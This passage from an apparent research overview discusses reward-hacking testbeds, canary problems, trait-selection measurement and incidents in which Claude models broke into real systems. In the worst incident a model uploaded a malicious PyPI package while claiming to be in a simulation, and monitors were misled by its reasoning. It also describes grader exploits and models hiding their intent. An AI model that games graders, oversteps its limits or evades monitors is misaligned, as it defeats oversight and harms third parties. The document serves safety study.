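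The researchers tested the penalty with an ideal detector, since they knew exactly which rollouts were hacks. They point out that comparing files would be enough to detect hacks here, because every hack on the puzzle requires editing a file. Most production tasks have exploits that this comparison would miss.

### EleutherAI's testbed

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader testbed called djinn, with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty grader, whose results are compared with those of a secure grader. Some exploits only require a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the grader calculates the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the policy's program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error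 messages.

EleutherAI found reward hacking much harder to produce than it had expected. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the settings, the mixture of exploits and the number of turns. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself.

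Some faulty graders had too few tests and accepted honest programs with bugs that the secure grader rejected, so part of that gap wasn't hacking. Anyone who measures hacking as the difference between two graders should read a sample of the programs they disagree on before trusting the figure.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Countdown-Code also found that Qwen3 models took longer to start hacking, so a safeguard may seem to work on Qwen3 only because the model would have hacked little without it.

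EleutherAI also proposes to test *canaries*, which are easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation set as a warning of hacking elsewhere. If a policy hacks canaries 2% of the time, there is a 98% chance of at least one hack in 200 attempts. The policy should never train on these problems, because that would encourage hacking. It isn't yet clear whether a policy that exploits subtle faults would also exploit obvious ones, or the reverse.

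### What planted loopholes show about natural ones

Planted loopholes give exact labels, which natural ones almost never do. They let researchers compare detectors fairly on the same hacks, and they can show that a safeguard fails. If a monitor misses the policy plainly rewriting a test file, researchers can reject the monitor without a production run.

Tests with planted loopholes provide much less information about how often hacking occurs. A researcher can make an exploit easier to find by adding a hint, hacked examples or a permissive prompt like the one in the HACKTRACE experiments. A policy can also leave a planted loophole unused, as happened with EleutherAI's Qwen models and in two of the CHERRL runs. A production run may contain thousands of unknown faults, so a low rate of hacking on any one planted fault doesn't set an upper bound on the total amount of hacking.

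Planted hacks are also simpler. Those in Countdown-Code are obvious and take a single turn. Khalifa and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a model under stronger optimisation pressure learned to hide its intent in its reasoning while continuing to hack. A detector with 95% recall on rewritten tests may not have the same recall on hacks where the model hides its intent.

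The way a model learns to misbehave can affect where it misbehaves. Astral Codex Ten contrasts Hacker-Opus, which mostly misbehaved when a grader was present, with a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it began to give harmful advice in ordinary conversation. The methods and models also differed in other ways. A test without a visible grader could have caught the model trained on insecure code and missed Hacker-Opus.

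One compromise is to reuse natural hacks from earlier runs. A team can save the faulty version of each environment before repairing it, group the faults by type, and hold some types back when building a detector. The test then uses real faults that policies exploited, though it leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

Tasks with no honest solution can help test the safeguards. Khalifa and colleagues mention ImpossibleBench, where any pass is direct evidence of hacking, so the developer doesn't need human labels or a list of exploits. These tasks belong in an evaluation because training on them would reward only hacks.

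### Measuring which pressures make a trait more common

A testbed can show that hacking has increased without showing why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as flattery or rewriting tests, more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed TSD with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they report checking it empirically across several training pipelines and models. TSD is meant to replace verbal arguments about why a trait spread with quantities that people can compare and test.

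*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

- *Selection*: rollouts with more of the trait become more or less probable.
- *Transmission*: the trait itself changes within a rollout. For a trait measured in the model's activations, the same text can get a different score after the weights change.

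The experiment trained a model on school mathematics for 20 steps and tracked features of its activations. The researchers kept the trait scores fixed to isolate selection. For three example features, the initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of the change, but not its exact size or path. This is a useful check of the method, but the run was short and didn't involve reward hacking.

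The selection part is approximately the same covariance rule that describes how a judge's bias spreads. Because covariances add, a developer can calculate the contribution of each component when the reward has several, which can help find a faulty reward.

Suppose half of a policy's answers contain needless caveats, the problem that contributed to Anthropic's February rollback. In this invented example, answers with caveats average 0.50 for correctness and 0.80 for honesty, and answers without them average 0.75 and 0.40. With p at 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and it multiplies the difference between the averages:

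- Correctness contributes 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.75) = −0.0625.
- Honesty contributes 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) = +0.10.

The total is +0.0375, so caveats become more common, and the honesty reward is the cause. Halving its weight would lower the total to −0.0125, and caveats would start to become less common. The developer can test this prediction with a short run.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. It estimates the push that a behaviour gets from each batch as:

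push = k × π × A

The push on a behaviour is kπA, where π is the share of rollouts with the behaviour, A is their average advantage, and k is a constant for the training recipe. A hack in 1% of rollouts with an average advantage of +2 gets a push of 0.02k, while one in 10% of rollouts with an average advantage of +0.5 gets 0.05k. According to the report, combining prevalence and advantage predicted behaviour after training more accurately than prevalence alone. The developers compared predicted and actual reward gains over 318 training runs.

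These calculations depend on a detector that recognises the trait, so they miss whatever the detector misses. Measuring covariance within one environment also misses behaviour learned in another. The models in Countdown-Code never received a reward on HumanEval, so no calculation on HumanEval rollouts could have explained why they began to hack there.

### What pre-release audits missed

Even careful tests can leave out the situation in which a model misbehaves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

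In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly claiming to be in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

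Anthropic had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and also had no permitted solution. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who study how to measure reward-seeking, describe the general problem with a well-known example. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right. This looked the same as seeking the coin unless the coin was moved. Similarly, when a security exercise has a permitted solution, a model that respects the limits and one that pursues only task completion can behave the same way.

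Anthropic has since added tests that separate the two:

- A misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems.
- Tasks that the model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.
- A scenario based on part of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

In a recreation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. It was simulated, so the test can't establish what they would do on a real network. Anthropic also used language models to grade many of the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

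The company also ran its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that read transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A developer can test for this weakness by giving a monitor the same actions with and without the reasoning.

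Three incidents are a very small test, because a monitor that catches all three could still have a true recall as low as 37%, even if the cases were a random sample. Anthropic's first search for further incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of 481 million transcripts passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding four known cases is a useful check on the scan, but it can't rule out kinds of incident that the scan can't detect.

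Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training. It found biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate of such reasoning didn't rise during those runs, so reward hacking remains only one possible contributor. METR is investigating the incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.
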